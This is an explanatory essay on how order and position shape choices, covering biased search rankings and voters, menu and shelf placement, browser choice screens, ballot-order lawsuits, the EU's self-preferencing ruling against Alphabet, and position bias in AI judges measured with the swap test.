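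| Experiment | People shown a biased ranking | Relative rise in support | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| 2017, no alert | 800 | 39.0% | 19.1 |
| 2017, banner | 800 | 22.1% | 11.0 |
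| 2017, banner and labels | 800 | 13.8% | 6.5 |

The banner reduced the effect by almost half without significantly changing which results people clicked. People therefore seem to have discounted what they read, rather than just reading different results, although the experiment could have missed a modest change in clicks (p = 0.07). The labels, by contrast, led people to open more of the lower results.

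Among those who saw no alert, 8.1% noticed the bias. Support for the favoured candidate rose by a relative 67.9% in this group, compared with 36.8% among those who didn't notice. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the people who noticed took the ranking as the search engine's endorsement, and so as a sign that the candidate was good. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and someone who reads many one-sided pages has more chance both to notice the slant and to be persuaded by it.

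Epstein's testimony describes a more direct test of trust. He believes people learn to trust the top result because most searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer is nearly always first. In one experiment, his team put the answers to simple questions in random places on the list, and biased political rankings then had less influence on the participants. This fits his theory, but the scattered answers could also have taught people to read further down the page, which would have weakened the effect even if they trusted the top result as much as before.

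In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether order alone can change opinions. They chose five debated topics and recruited people with mild views. Each participant saw a set of results that was balanced overall but had one of three degrees of ranking bias. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, attitudes changed by similar amounts whatever the degree of bias. In an analysis they had not planned, people tended to move towards the majority view among the results they had examined.

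This suggests that a biased ranking changes people's opinions mainly by affecting what they read. That is consistent with the earlier experiments, where people had 30 pages to choose from and nearly all the top ones supported the same side. It is evidence against the idea that voters read both sides and then believe the higher-ranked one. Trust may still play some role, since people gave less weight to similar reading when a banner alert warned them about it.

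People with firm opinions may be harder to persuade. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) describes an experiment on atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms, in which some participants saw a ranking biased against their strong view. Labels showing each result's stance led people to click on results with a wider range of views, but the researchers found no systematic change of opinion.

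### From undecided participants to elections

Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn in a two-candidate election with the formula

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those voters who are undecided, and VMP is vote manipulation power. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%, the margin is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%. With the VMP of 10.6% from India, the margin would be about 0.8%, and possibly less in a three-way race.

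Epstein has since made much larger claims. In a chapter published by ProMarket, he wrote that Google has probably been determining the outcomes of "upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. He also testified that Google moved more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Epstein and Robertson had reported that nearly a quarter of national elections end with a margin below 3%, but Google could decide one of these only if its rankings strongly favoured the side that would otherwise have lost. Epstein says that his monitoring project, which records what real voters see on their screens, has found such bias. The experiments cannot confirm this, because they show only what a biased ranking might do.

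The formula also assumes that all undecided voters use search engines to learn about candidates and are equally easy to influence. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objects to both assumptions. In the American online experiment, people who said they were familiar with the candidates moved about half as much as those who were not (relative rises of 19.3% and 38.7%).

The searches in the 2017 experiments were artificial. Participants could not change the query, saw only the most one-sided pages the researchers had found, and searched just once, without the news, advertisements and conversations that surround a real campaign. They also probably had no strong opinions about British politics. Epstein and colleagues listed most of these limits and called their results an upper bound on how much biased rankings influence undecided voters.

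Epstein and Robertson conceded in 2015 that the effect might last only hours, but argued that real voters would see biased results many times and that repetition should strengthen the effect. A later experiment, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, supports the claim about repetition. The relative rise was 14.3% after one biased search and 22.6% after three. All three searches favoured the same candidate, however, so the experiment didn't test what happens when voters also hear from the other side.

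Epstein and Robertson argued that a rival campaign can answer an advertisement but not a ranking that it cannot detect or control. They could also cite the Indian experiment, where biased rankings still had an effect on participants who were living through a real campaign. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* reports that researchers have fully or partly replicated the effect many times. But replications with unfamiliar candidates do not show how large it would be in a real election. The Indian experiment comes closest to showing this. One biased search there gained the favoured candidate 3.6 percentage points, compared with 18.6 in the American experiment about Australia.

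## First, last and middle places on menus and displays

Diners slightly favour the first and last dishes on a menu, but people taking one of several identical cans from a shelf favour the middle. *Location, Location, Location*, Bar-Hillel's 2011 survey, describes an advantage for the middle as the most common result when people choose from options shown together. Other studies had found advantages for the first place, the last or both.

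### A student menu and a Tel Aviv café

Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011), in *Nudge to nobesity II*, tested menus in two experiments. In the first, 240 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem chose an appetiser, a main course, a soft drink and a dessert from an Israeli pizzeria chain's dishes, listed without prices. One student, drawn by lottery, won the meal they had chosen.

Each student saw one of four versions of the menu. The four appetisers were listed in the sequences 1234, 4321, 2143 and 3412, so each appeared in every place once. The longer categories followed the same scheme, swapping dishes at the ends with dishes in the middle. From top to bottom, the four places on the appetiser list received 66, 50, 53 and 71 orders; an even split would have been 60 each. Across all categories, dishes received 505 orders (56%) when they were at or next to an end and 399 (44%) when they were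 in or next to the middle. Dishes in the top half of the list were ordered no more often than those in the bottom half.

The second experiment took place in a small café in Tel Aviv, which alternated its usual menu with one that swapped items between the ends and the middle of three categories: coffee with alcohol, soft drinks and desserts. The café used each menu for 15 days, spread equally over the days of the week, and its waiters discreetly recorded 951 orders from these categories. The items that moved received 383 orders (55%) when they were at or next to an end and 313 (45%) when they were in or next to the middle.

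Orders for items that the altered menu moved towards the ends rose from 214 to 264, while orders for those it moved away from the ends fell from 119 to 99. The café took more orders on days with the altered menu, which had moved several popular items to the ends, so busier days alone could have produced some of the gap between end and middle positions. But they cannot explain why items moved away from the ends lost orders.

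A split of 55% to 45% is a relative gain of about a fifth, so a dish that attracts 20% of diners on average would attract about 18% in the middle and 22% at an end. Items at the ends were "up to twice as popular", according to the paper's summary, but among items with at least 24 orders, only the café's croissant reached that figure, with 18 orders in first place and 9 in fifth. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

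No single item on the students' menu showed a statistically significant effect, but each had too few orders to reliably detect a small one. A study would need about 780 orders for an item to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 split, and lemonade, the most popular, had 105. The evidence for an effect is its consistency across items. Of the 16 that at least 24 students ordered, 14 did better at or near the ends, one did equally well and one did worse.

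The café result is less certain. Cola accounted for 28 of the 70 extra orders at the ends, and the overall difference would not be statistically significant without it. Some customers also ordered several items or came back on other days, so the 951 orders are weaker evidence than 951 independent choices would be.

### Where the middle does best

Most studies that found an advantage for the middle used identical or nearly identical options. *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* (Rodway, Schepman and Thoma, 2016) describes several. In 1995 Christenfeld reported that people favoured the middle cubicles in a row of four toilets, and a middle circle when putting a cross in one of three or four. Shaw and colleagues offered 109 people three marker pens in a plastic case taped to a wall, and the middle pen was the most popular.

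People can also favour the middle option when the options differ. Valenzuela and Raghubir found that people favoured the candidate in the middle of a photograph of job applicants, and attributed this to a belief that the best and most popular items are in the centre. In the eye-tracking study by Reutskaja and colleagues, people chose the central product in an on-screen three-by-three grid 60% more often than similar products elsewhere in the grid.

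People do not always prefer the middle item in a row of identical goods. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson asked people to compare four pairs of stockings without telling them that the pairs were the same. Participants strongly preferred the pair on the far right, which they also examined last.

### Bar-Hillel's explanation and its hard cases

Bar-Hillel points out that diners read a menu in sequence, but her explanation also depends on whether the chooser is trying to match or outwit somebody else. The table follows the summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*.

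| Kind of choice | Example | Favoured places | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else involved, nothing to read | Identical cans on a shelf | Middle | The middle is easiest to reach |
| Nobody else involved, options read in turn | Restaurant menu | First and last | People remember the ends of a series best |
| Two people trying to make the same choice | Agreeing on a meeting place without talking | Conspicuous places, often the first | Each expects the other to choose them |
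| One person hiding something from another | Multiple-choice test | Middle | Conspicuous places are poor hiding places |

The last row shows why tests differ from menus even though people read both line by line. Bar-Hillel's student Yigal Attali found that people who write test questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle, so someone who guesses a middle answer may be responding sensibly to that habit.

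People may choose items from the middle of a shelf more often because those items are easy to reach. Rozin and colleagues studied a salad bar with three rows of food, where people had to stretch under a plastic shield to reach the middle row. Food was more popular in the outer rows, which is consistent with this explanation.

Memory explains the menu results less well, because a diner holding a printed menu has little need to remember it. In 2011 Dayan and Bar-Hillel set aside research on remembering lists, partly because it deals with memory and not choice, and admitted that they had no satisfying explanation. If memory were the cause, the very first and last dishes should gain the most. On the students' menu, dishes next to the ends gained about as much as those at the ends. In the café the gain was mainly at the very ends, but neither pattern is clear enough to show whether memory is the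 cause. The memory explanation partly fits ballots, since voters read the names in turn, but they favour the first name much more than the last.

Toilet cubicles are hard for the theory to explain. Choosing one requires no reading, and the left-hand cubicle in Christenfeld's row was the easiest to reach, yet people favoured the middle ones. Bar-Hillel accepts that ease of reach cannot explain this. Rodway and colleagues also cite choices on a screen or on paper, where reach hardly matters, and the three pens, which were almost equally easy to reach. If anything, the pens on either side would have made the middle one harder to grasp.

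Rodway and colleagues' most telling evidence compares attractive and unattractive options. They combined the results of an experiment by Li and Epley, in which people chose one of three faces or paintings, and converted the published percentages into numbers of people.

| Options | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attractive ones | 26 | 44 | 27 |
| Three unattractive ones | 23 | 28 | 45 |

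A difference this large between the two rows would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Reaching for the middle picture takes the same effort whether the pictures are beautiful or ugly, so ease of reach cannot explain the difference. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Rodway and others, people favoured the middle of five pictures when asked which they preferred, but not when asked which they liked least.

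Rodway and colleagues conclude that people use a rule of thumb that the best item is in the middle, and abandon the rule when none of the items is good. This does not explain why people's choices then shifted to the right instead of spreading evenly, or why diners favour the ends of a dessert list, where they could apply the same rule.

Attention could account for more of these results. Eye-tracking studies show that people look first at the middle of a display, which would explain a preference for the middle of a screen. By 2019 Bar-Hillel was citing visual attention as well as reach. Attention might also explain the difference between attractive and unattractive pictures, if looking longer at an ugly one makes it less appealing.

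Asking people to say their choice from such a display aloud, instead of pointing to it, could help to separate these explanations. Bar-Hillel predicted that they would then favour the ends. But if people choose the middle because they believe the best items are there, they should still favour it. Nobody had tried this experiment when Rodway and colleagues wrote in 2016.

### Canteens and price order

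Canteen studies are difficult to compare with menu studies because serving food in a different order usually changes more than its position. *Serving First in Isolation Increases Vegetable Intake among Elementary Schoolchildren* describes a trial in an American school of about 800 pupils. The children ate more carrots when the canteen served the carrots first than when it served them with the rest of the meal. But the carrots were the only food available for a few minutes, so the trial resembles temporarily leaving the other dishes off a menu. The researchers chose this method to avoid a comparison with tastier food.

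A Danish buffet trial has a similar problem. According to *Identifying effective interventions to promote consumption of protein-rich foods*, a 2022 systematic review, Kongsbak and colleagues changed the serving sequence for 33 men and put the fruit and vegetables in eight separate bowls. Another 32 men had all the salad ingredients together. The first group took an average of 156 grams of meatballs and the second took 195 grams. After adjusting for differences such as body mass, the researchers found no significant effect (p = 0.078). That is weak evidence that the changes did nothing, because a trial of 65 people could easily miss a real reduction of a fifth. Even if the effect had been significant, it could have been due to the separate bowls rather than the serving sequence.

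Sorting a menu by price changes only the order, but it moves every dish at once. Huff's *Money on the table* reports a field experiment in one upscale restaurant, where diners spent over 10% more when the menu listed items from most to least expensive than when it listed them in the reverse order.

The equal advantage for first and last places on the students' menu would not predict Huff's result. Reversing a price list swaps the cheapest and most expensive dishes, so both are still at an end. If the two ends gain equally, average spending should stay about the same. Huff's result would make sense if the top of the list had the larger advantage in that restaurant, or if a high first price made the later ones seem reasonable. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, and one restaurant with wealthy customers is too little evidence for advising others.

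### Choosing a browser

Phone and computer makers usually install a web browser and set it as the default. Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law on large technology companies, has required Apple and Google to show users a list of browsers, called a choice screen, and ask them to choose. Article 6(3) of the law requires the list to include the main providers but does not set their order.

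Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tested such screens before the rule took effect. For its *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023), about 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated device in an online survey. People answering on an Android phone set up a Samsung phone, and those on a Windows computer set up a Windows computer. Four-fifths of them saw a choice screen with either five or twelve browsers, with the most popular ones in random order. The table, calculated from Mozilla's *Annexes 1 to 3* (2023), shows the percentage of people who chose each browser when it was in each of the first four places.

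| Device and browser | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android: Chrome | 74.5% | 69.4% | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| Android: Firefox | 18.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 12.5% |
| Android: Samsung Internet | 15.0% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| Android: Opera | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Windows: Chrome | 51.0% | 53.7% | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Windows: Firefox | 28.3% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 26.1% |
| Windows: Edge | 18.9% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
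| Windows: Opera | 5.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

On Android, all four browsers had a significantly smaller share in fourth place than in first. Samsung Internet's share fell by half. Chrome's fell by 8.5 percentage points, which was only 11% of its share, probably because many people were looking for Chrome. On Windows, only Chrome and Edge had a significantly smaller share in fourth place than in first.

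The layout also differed, with Android phones showing the browsers in a vertical list and Windows computers showing them in horizontal rows of four. Mozilla concluded that order matters more in a vertical list. The contrast is clearest between the first two places. When Chrome moved from first to second, it lost 5.2 points on phones but gained 2.7 points on computers, though that gain could be due to chance. But the researchers did not assign the layouts at random, so differences between phone and computer users, or between small and large screens, may also have contributed.

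These results fit Bar-Hillel's distinction only loosely. A row of familiar logos needs little reading, so it should resemble a shelf and favour the middle. On Windows, Chrome's share averaged 51.2% in the two middle places of the row and 48.1% at the two ends, a difference barely distinguishable from chance, and the other three browsers showed no clear pattern. A vertical list with names and descriptions should resemble a menu and favour both ends. First place did best on phones, but last place did not gain on the screens with twelve browsers, where the seven least popular filled the bottom places in random order. On average, each of these seven was chosen by 0.9% of people when it was sixth and 0.6% when it was twelfth. So few people chose them that the experiment could have missed a small advantage for last place.

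Position mattered much less than the default. In the group that saw no choice screen, 49% expected to still be using the pre-set browser, Samsung Internet or Edge, six months later, compared with about 10% of people who had chosen from a screen while setting up the device. Timing mattered about as much as position. When the screen appeared only after people had clicked on the pre-set browser's icon, 19% chose that browser, compared with 11% when the same screen appeared during set-up.

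The participants had nothing at stake beyond a small payment, and the survey excluded more than 13,000 people who failed a test of whether they had understood the instructions. Careless people may be especially likely to take the first option, so excluding them could have made the measured effects too small. Mozilla also has a commercial interest in how regulators design these screens. It reported that order affected Firefox and Opera less than the large companies' browsers, which is true in percentage points, but Chrome lost the least relative to its popularity.

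DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, ran tests with 12,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. According to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020), participants scrolled through the search engines on offer before choosing one. This suggests that many people don't just take the first acceptable name, although they may have been looking for a name they already had in mind.

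On real phones, the screens themselves can have large effects. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox had 113% more daily users on Apple devices than it would otherwise have had, and 12% more on Android. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Android showed it mainly on new devices, which probably explains much of the difference. Mozilla's data do not include where Firefox appeared on each person's list, so the study could not measure how much of the increase depended on its position.

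A field experiment on people's own iPhones may provide that evidence for search engines. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a plan to have one group choose a default from Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, and another choose from the same five with Google last. The researchers will follow people's actual searches and check again later whether any change has lasted. They were still collecting data when they published the plan.

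## What the law counts as a fair order

Somebody's name has to come first on a ballot, so an order can't be unfair merely because one candidate gains from it. Courts, legislators and regulators have relied on at least four ideas of what makes an order fair:

- Every option has an equal chance of getting the good places.
- The people who set the order do not gain from it.
- The order reflects some relevant merit.
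- The order follows a rule fixed in advance, whoever that rule later helps.

American states have very different rules for ordering their general-election ballots. The table gives some of the rules in force in 2020, according to the survey in *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State* (2020), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

| State | Who comes first |
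|---|---|
| Florida and 11 others | The party that did best in the last election for governor or another state office |
| Tennessee | The party with a majority in the state legislature |
| Minnesota | The major party that won the fewest votes in the last election |
| Delaware | Democrats, followed by Republicans |
| Alabama | The candidate whose surname comes first in the alphabet |
| Arkansas | The winner of a lottery |
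| Kentucky | Different candidates in different congressional districts |

Legislators fixed all these rules in advance, even Delaware's, which favours the same party every time. Fixing a rule in advance stops officials from rearranging the names once they know who is running, but it doesn't guarantee a fair order, because legislators can still choose a rule that suits their own party.

Equal chances can mean a lottery, which gives every candidate the same chance of coming first, or rotation, which puts every candidate first on a share of the ballots. With a lottery, the order can still decide a close election. Suppose 49.5% of voters support Ash, 48.5% support Birch, and the other 2% vote for whoever comes first. If the lottery puts Birch on top, Birch wins by 50.5% to 49.5%, although more people prefer Ash. If rotation puts each name first for half the voters, the 2% splits evenly and Ash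 wins by the same margin.

### Incumbents and the alphabet in California

In 1973 the city of Santa Monica listed incumbents first on its council ballot and challengers after them, with each group in alphabetical order. Two challengers, Renee Gould and Richard Palmer, sued. After a four-day trial, the judge found that the first four places on the ballot brought candidates extra votes. Four seats were up for election, and the four incumbents running for them joined the city's appeal.

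The Supreme Court of California ruled unanimously against Santa Monica in *Gould v. Grubb* (1975). The city had objected that none of the experts had studied its elections. The experts replied that such a study would have been of little use, because the city had never rotated the order of names, so they could not separate the effect of a candidate's ballot position from that of the candidate's popularity. The court accepted evidence from other places because nothing suggested that Santa Monica's voters were unusual.

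Because the order of names affected the right to vote, the court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that a rule is necessary for a compelling public purpose. The city said its rule helped voters find the incumbent quickly, but the court replied that the ballot could identify the incumbent in print. A brief supporting the city argued that someone has to benefit from the top place, so the city could reasonably choose incumbents. The court rejected this too, because rotation can spread most of the benefit among the candidates and because a government may not deliberately favour incumbents in a way that distorts the vote.

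The court struck down alphabetical order because it puts the same people at a disadvantage in every election, even though it helps voters find a name on a long list and councilmen cannot arrange it to suit themselves. It found a lottery acceptable because a lottery does not keep harming the same group. The justices called rotation the most equitable method but left the choice to legislators.

The court allowed a lottery, though its own reasoning seems to require more. It worried, among other things, that careless voters could help a candidate with fewer real supporters win. That can still happen under a lottery, but the candidate who benefits is chosen at random. California's local elections use a lottery without rotation, and Meredith and Salant found that the candidates listed first win office more often than they otherwise would.

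### The governor's party in Florida and Arizona

A Democratic legislature passed Florida's law in 1951. By 2020 it had put Democrats first in 20 general elections and Republicans first in 14, including the ten most recent. In 2018 three voters and six organisations that supported the Democrats sued to overturn the law.

At the trial, Jon Krosnick, whose research on Ohio and California appears earlier, estimated that being listed first had given Florida candidates an average advantage of about five percentage points. Michael Barber, an opposing expert, disputed his methods. The judge accepted the estimate, although it is far larger than any effect Ho and Imai found for major parties in California's general elections.

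Another expert, Paul Herrnson, testified that voters sometimes mark the name next to the one they want. With three candidates, supporters of the middle one can mistakenly mark the name above or below, while supporters of the other two have only one adjacent name to mark by mistake. Herrnson concluded that second place is especially bad. But the middle candidate also gains stray votes from both neighbours, so the net loss depends on how popular the neighbours are. Florida lists its two leading parties first, so the party in second place can lose votes to a minor candidate below and gain few in return.

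The judge struck down the law and told Florida that it could rotate the names or use an order that ignored party, such as a lottery or the alphabet. Another court, however, had found alphabetical order unconstitutional.

In September 2020 the Eleventh Circuit ordered the case dismissed. It held that voters have no legal right to see their candidate win, and that the plaintiffs had sued the wrong official, Florida's Secretary of State, because county officials decide how to print the names. Saunders reports in *Court adds to fight over ballot order law* that the court had already ruled on these grounds in April, but the September opinion added a much broader reason, that federal courts cannot decide what a fair ballot order is.

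The model for this argument was *Rucho v. Common Cause*, in which the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that federal courts can't judge partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to help a party. The appeals judges listed several orders that someone might call fair:

- The two major parties share first place equally.
- All parties on the ballot share it equally, including the smallest.
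- A party with 20% of registered voters comes first on 20% of ballots.
- The weakest major party comes first, as in Minnesota.
- Every party can win first place by winning the governorship, as in Florida.

The judges found nothing in the Constitution that would let them choose between these ideals. Even with an agreed ideal, they would have had to decide how far from it was too far. A two-point advantage might decide elections in a closely divided state but make no difference in a safe one.

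The plaintiffs warned that under this reasoning a state could print the names of the governor's party in larger type or put a thumbs-up beside them. The court answered that judges could still review such laws, because the Constitution limits what states may put on a ballot. It therefore treated name order differently from other features that might influence a careless voter.

The court refused to rehear the case that October. Ballot Access News' *Eleventh Circuit Won’t Rehear Florida Democratic Party Lawsuit on Ballot Order* called the ruling sharply at odds with 50 years of decisions by other federal courts.

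Arizona's law resembles Florida's but works county by county, listing first the party that won the most votes for governor there. A trial judge relied on the Florida ruling to dismiss a Democratic challenge. In *Mecinas v. Hobbs* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Arizona, disagreed and revived the case. The court reasoned that judges struggle to say what fair electoral districts would look like, but a state can easily list candidates on some basis other than party. Courts had also been deciding disputes over ballot order for decades. The Democratic National Committee could sue without showing that the order had changed a result, because competing at a disadvantage was enough of an injury.

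The Arizona ruling is more convincing than the Florida argument on whether courts can act. Judges can reject one order without choosing the best one, as California's court did when it left the choice to legislators. But the disagreement over alphabetical order supports part of the Florida argument, since even judges who agree that an order can be unfair disagree about which orders are neutral.

Neither appeals court decided whether putting the governor's party first is unconstitutional, and the Arizona case ended before trial. The defendant, Arizona's Secretary of State Katie Hobbs, was by then running for governor as a Democrat. She and the plaintiffs reached a settlement dated 2 May 2022, according to the *Brief in response* (2022). The state government had tried to join the case to defend the law. When the court refused, the state objected in its *Petition for Rehearing and Rehearing En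 Banc* (2022), then took the dispute to the US Supreme Court in its *Petition for Writ* (2022).

Arizona's law passed in 1979 with support from both parties. The vote was 28 to 2 in the state Senate and 40 to 11 in the House, according to the State of Arizona's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2022). One party is therefore unlikely to have designed the rule to hurt the other. But the law also puts new parties below those that ran in the last election, and independents below all the parties, and support from Democrats and Republicans is no evidence that the law is fair to these candidates.

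The rule was still in use in September 2026, when Fischer's *Party performance decides ballot order in Arizona elections* described the continuing debate about it. The party it benefits can change quickly. In 2022 Republicans were due to come first in 11 of the 15 counties, according to Blog for Arizona's *Placing GOP Candidates at Top of Ballot is Unlawful, 9th Circuit Rules*, whose headline overstates the court's ruling. One of the 11 was Maricopa, which has more voters than the other 14 counties combined. The 2026 ballots followed the 2022 vote for governor. Hobbs, a Democrat, won that race and carried Maricopa, so Democrats came first there under the law they had challenged.

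### New Jersey's county line

Until 2024, primary ballots in 19 of New Jersey's 21 counties gave a prominent column or row, called the county line, to the candidates whom the local party had endorsed. The party's choices for offices from president to sheriff appeared there together under one slogan. In most of the United States, ballots instead group all the candidates for each office in a separate block.

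State law had let candidates group themselves in this way, known as bracketing, since 1941. The modern county line developed after 1989, when the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on party endorsements in primaries and New Jersey's courts began to remove similar limits (Biryukov, 2024, *A Revamped Ballot Design Jumpstarts Democracy in New Jersey*).

The layout was partly random. Each county clerk drew an office by lot, and the candidates for that office filled the first columns. In years with an election for governor or US senator, state law required the clerk to start with that office. Candidates for other offices who had bracketed with one of these candidates went in that candidate's column. Anyone outside a bracket had no chance of the first column, and could end up several columns away or underneath a rival for the same office.

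Andy Kim, a congressman running for the US Senate, and two candidates for the House of Representatives challenged New Jersey's county-line system in February 2024. The federal district court's opinion in *Kim v. Hanlon* (D.N.J. 2024) relies on two experts for the effect of the county line. Julia Sass Rubin examined 37 primary contests from 2012 to 2022. In 35 of them, candidates did better where they were on the county line than where they were endorsed but had no line. The differences ranged from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 45. Josh Pasek ran a voting experiment with 1,393 volunteers in two congressional districts, comparing county-line ballots with ballots arranged by office.

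Something besides position differed in each comparison, so these figures don't isolate the effect of position. The table lists these differences. It includes a figure from Rubin's earlier research, as Biryukov reports it.

| Comparison | Advantage | What differs besides place |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with party support and the line, against candidates without them (Rubin, earlier work) | 38 points | Endorsement, party resources, grouping |
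| Endorsed candidates with the line, against endorsed candidates without it (Rubin) | 12 points on average | Grouping, county |
| Endorsed candidates in one column, against the same candidates in separate office blocks (Pasek) | 11.6% | Grouping, visibility of rivals |

Rubin's later comparison removes much of the effect of endorsement, which may be why the figure falls from 38 points to 12. But counties with a line may also have stronger party organisations, with more canvassers. Asked by the defence about other possible causes, Rubin replied that her statistics were meant to describe a pattern. Pasek's experiment avoids differences in local campaigning, but a shared column changes several things at once. It puts a little-known candidate for sheriff under a famous name and makes it easy to vote straight down the list. It can also place rivals so far away that some voters never see them,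 which is closer to leaving them off the ballot than to listing them second.

Another of Pasek's results comes closer to isolating the effect of position. Among bracketed candidates who shared the ballot with other bracketed candidates, those listed earlier did 8.2% better than chance in one district and 11.1% better in the other. These gains are still well above the usual ones in real primaries, possibly because volunteers in an experiment have not lived through a campaign. Biryukov reports that Pasek found much larger effects when the candidates were little known and no incumbent was running.

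The judge, Zahid Quraishi, did not need to determine how much of the advantage came from position alone, because the plaintiffs were challenging the whole layout and he had to decide only whether they were likely to win at trial. He found that the layout severely burdened their rights by giving rivals an advantage and by pressing candidates to appear beside people they did not support. By the time of the ruling, Kim had accepted the line in 16 counties and his main opponent had withdrawn, but Quraishi held that the pressure to appear beside such people was still harming Kim.

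The county clerks argued that the design gave voters a clear and manageable ballot. The judge pointed to Mercer County's 2020 Democratic primary, in which rivals for one office appeared in the same column. Nearly a third of voters there marked more than one rival, which invalidated their votes. On 29 March 2024 he ordered the clerks to use office blocks in that June's primary. The order applied only to the Democratic primary, so most Republican ballots kept the old design that year.

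In March 2025 the governor signed a law changing the design of primary ballots. In *New Law Preserves Anti-Democratic Ballot Design*, Rodriguez (2025) welcomed the end of the county line but objected that the law still let candidates with a shared slogan appear as a group. If grouping caused much of the old advantage, reordering the names would not remove all of it.

The lawsuit ended on 4 August 2026, when Bergen County, the last defendant, agreed never to use the old format again. Winger (2026) points out in *Last Remaining New Jersey County Agrees to Settle 2024 Lawsuit* that most of New Jersey's November ballots still have one column for Democrats, one for Republicans and a third for everyone else. Winger blames this layout for the unusually low vote shares of the state's minor parties. The layout may well contribute, but a comparison between states can't separate its effect from the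 effects of other differences between New Jersey and the rest.

### Google's own services

Giving candidates equal chances of being listed first makes sense because the voters, not the officials who print the ballot, are supposed to judge them. People use a search engine to sort results for them, so a fair search ranking has to reflect merit rather than be random. But Google owns services that compete for places on its results pages, so it has a reason to rank those services higher than they deserve.

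Article 6(5) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the law behind the browser choice screens in the last section, deals with this conflict. Companies covered by the law must rank services on fair and non-discriminatory conditions, and may not treat their own more favourably than similar ones from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had broken this rule. The decision covers Alphabet's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games.

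The Commission applied a test with three conditions, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The test is met if Google shows a service on its results pages that is distinct from the search engine, other companies have similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service better.

A search for "play solitaire", for example, produced a box with a play button and a menu of other games. Google had written the games itself instead of finding them on the web, so the Commission classed the box as a separate service rather than a search result. It reached a similar conclusion about football scores, which Google showed in a special panel using data licensed mainly from selected suppliers. Rival sports sites such as Kicker.de appeared as ordinary links.

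As with the county line, position is only part of the advantage. Moving the football panel below the link to Kicker.de would change the order, but people could still read the score without visiting any site. To treat rivals equally, Google would also have to give them access to the same kind of display or give up its own.

None of the European rule's three conditions depends on how many clicks a higher place brings, so a ban on favouring one's own services can apply even where the position effect is small or unknown. In the American cases, by contrast, lawyers and experts argued over how many votes first place adds. The difficulty under the European rule is deciding which services are distinct and which are similar, and Alphabet contested the Commission's reading of "similar". It also maintained that the changes it had made by March 2024, when the rule took effect, were enough, and it had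 made no more by its next annual report.

The Commission fined Alphabet €460 million, which Rijo puts at 0.13% of its turnover, for a breach lasting 28 months. It also ordered the company to end the favourable treatment and explain how it would comply, or face further payments. Rijo notes that the finding does not cover Google's AI Overviews.

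## Position effects when an AI model does the choosing

Ballot laws and rules on search rankings are written for human readers, but the reader may now be an AI model. Shopping agents, which are models that can operate a browser or a store's software, compare products and buy one for a user who may never see the alternatives. Developers also often use another model to judge which of two AI-written answers is better, because human judges are slow and expensive.

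Order changes many of the choices AI models make, and in some experiments it changes them far more than it changes people's. The effort of reading further down a page explains much of the effect in people, but it need not influence models, which do not get bored.

### The swap test

The usual check is the swap test, in which researchers present two options in both orders and see whether the model picks the same one each time. Suppose a model judges two explanations of the tides. A mentions only the Moon, and B covers both the Moon and the Sun. If the model picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, it is choosing by position rather than content. The table shows all four possible results.

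| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Prefers A |
| B | B | Prefers B |
| A | B | Takes the first place |
| B | A | Takes the second place |

A single reversal after the options are swapped proves little, because many models give different answers when they receive the same prompt twice. Over many pairs, random changes should make the judge choose the first position in both orders about as often as the second position in both orders. If one of these results is much more common, the judge favours that position.

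Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why researchers need both orders. In their model of a judge, the odds of choosing A over B depend on the odds q that the content alone would give and on a factor b for the place:

odds when A is first = q × b

odds when A is second = q / b

Testing only one order can't distinguish a preference for A's content (a high q) from an advantage for first place (a high b). When both orders are tested, multiplying the odds of choosing A in each order gives q², and dividing the odds when A is first by the odds when A is second gives b². For example, if a judge picks A 90% of the time when A is first (odds of 9 to 1) and 50% of the time when A is second (1 to 1), then q and b are both 3. The judge would choose A 75% of the time on content alone, and first place triples the odds of whichever answer is there.

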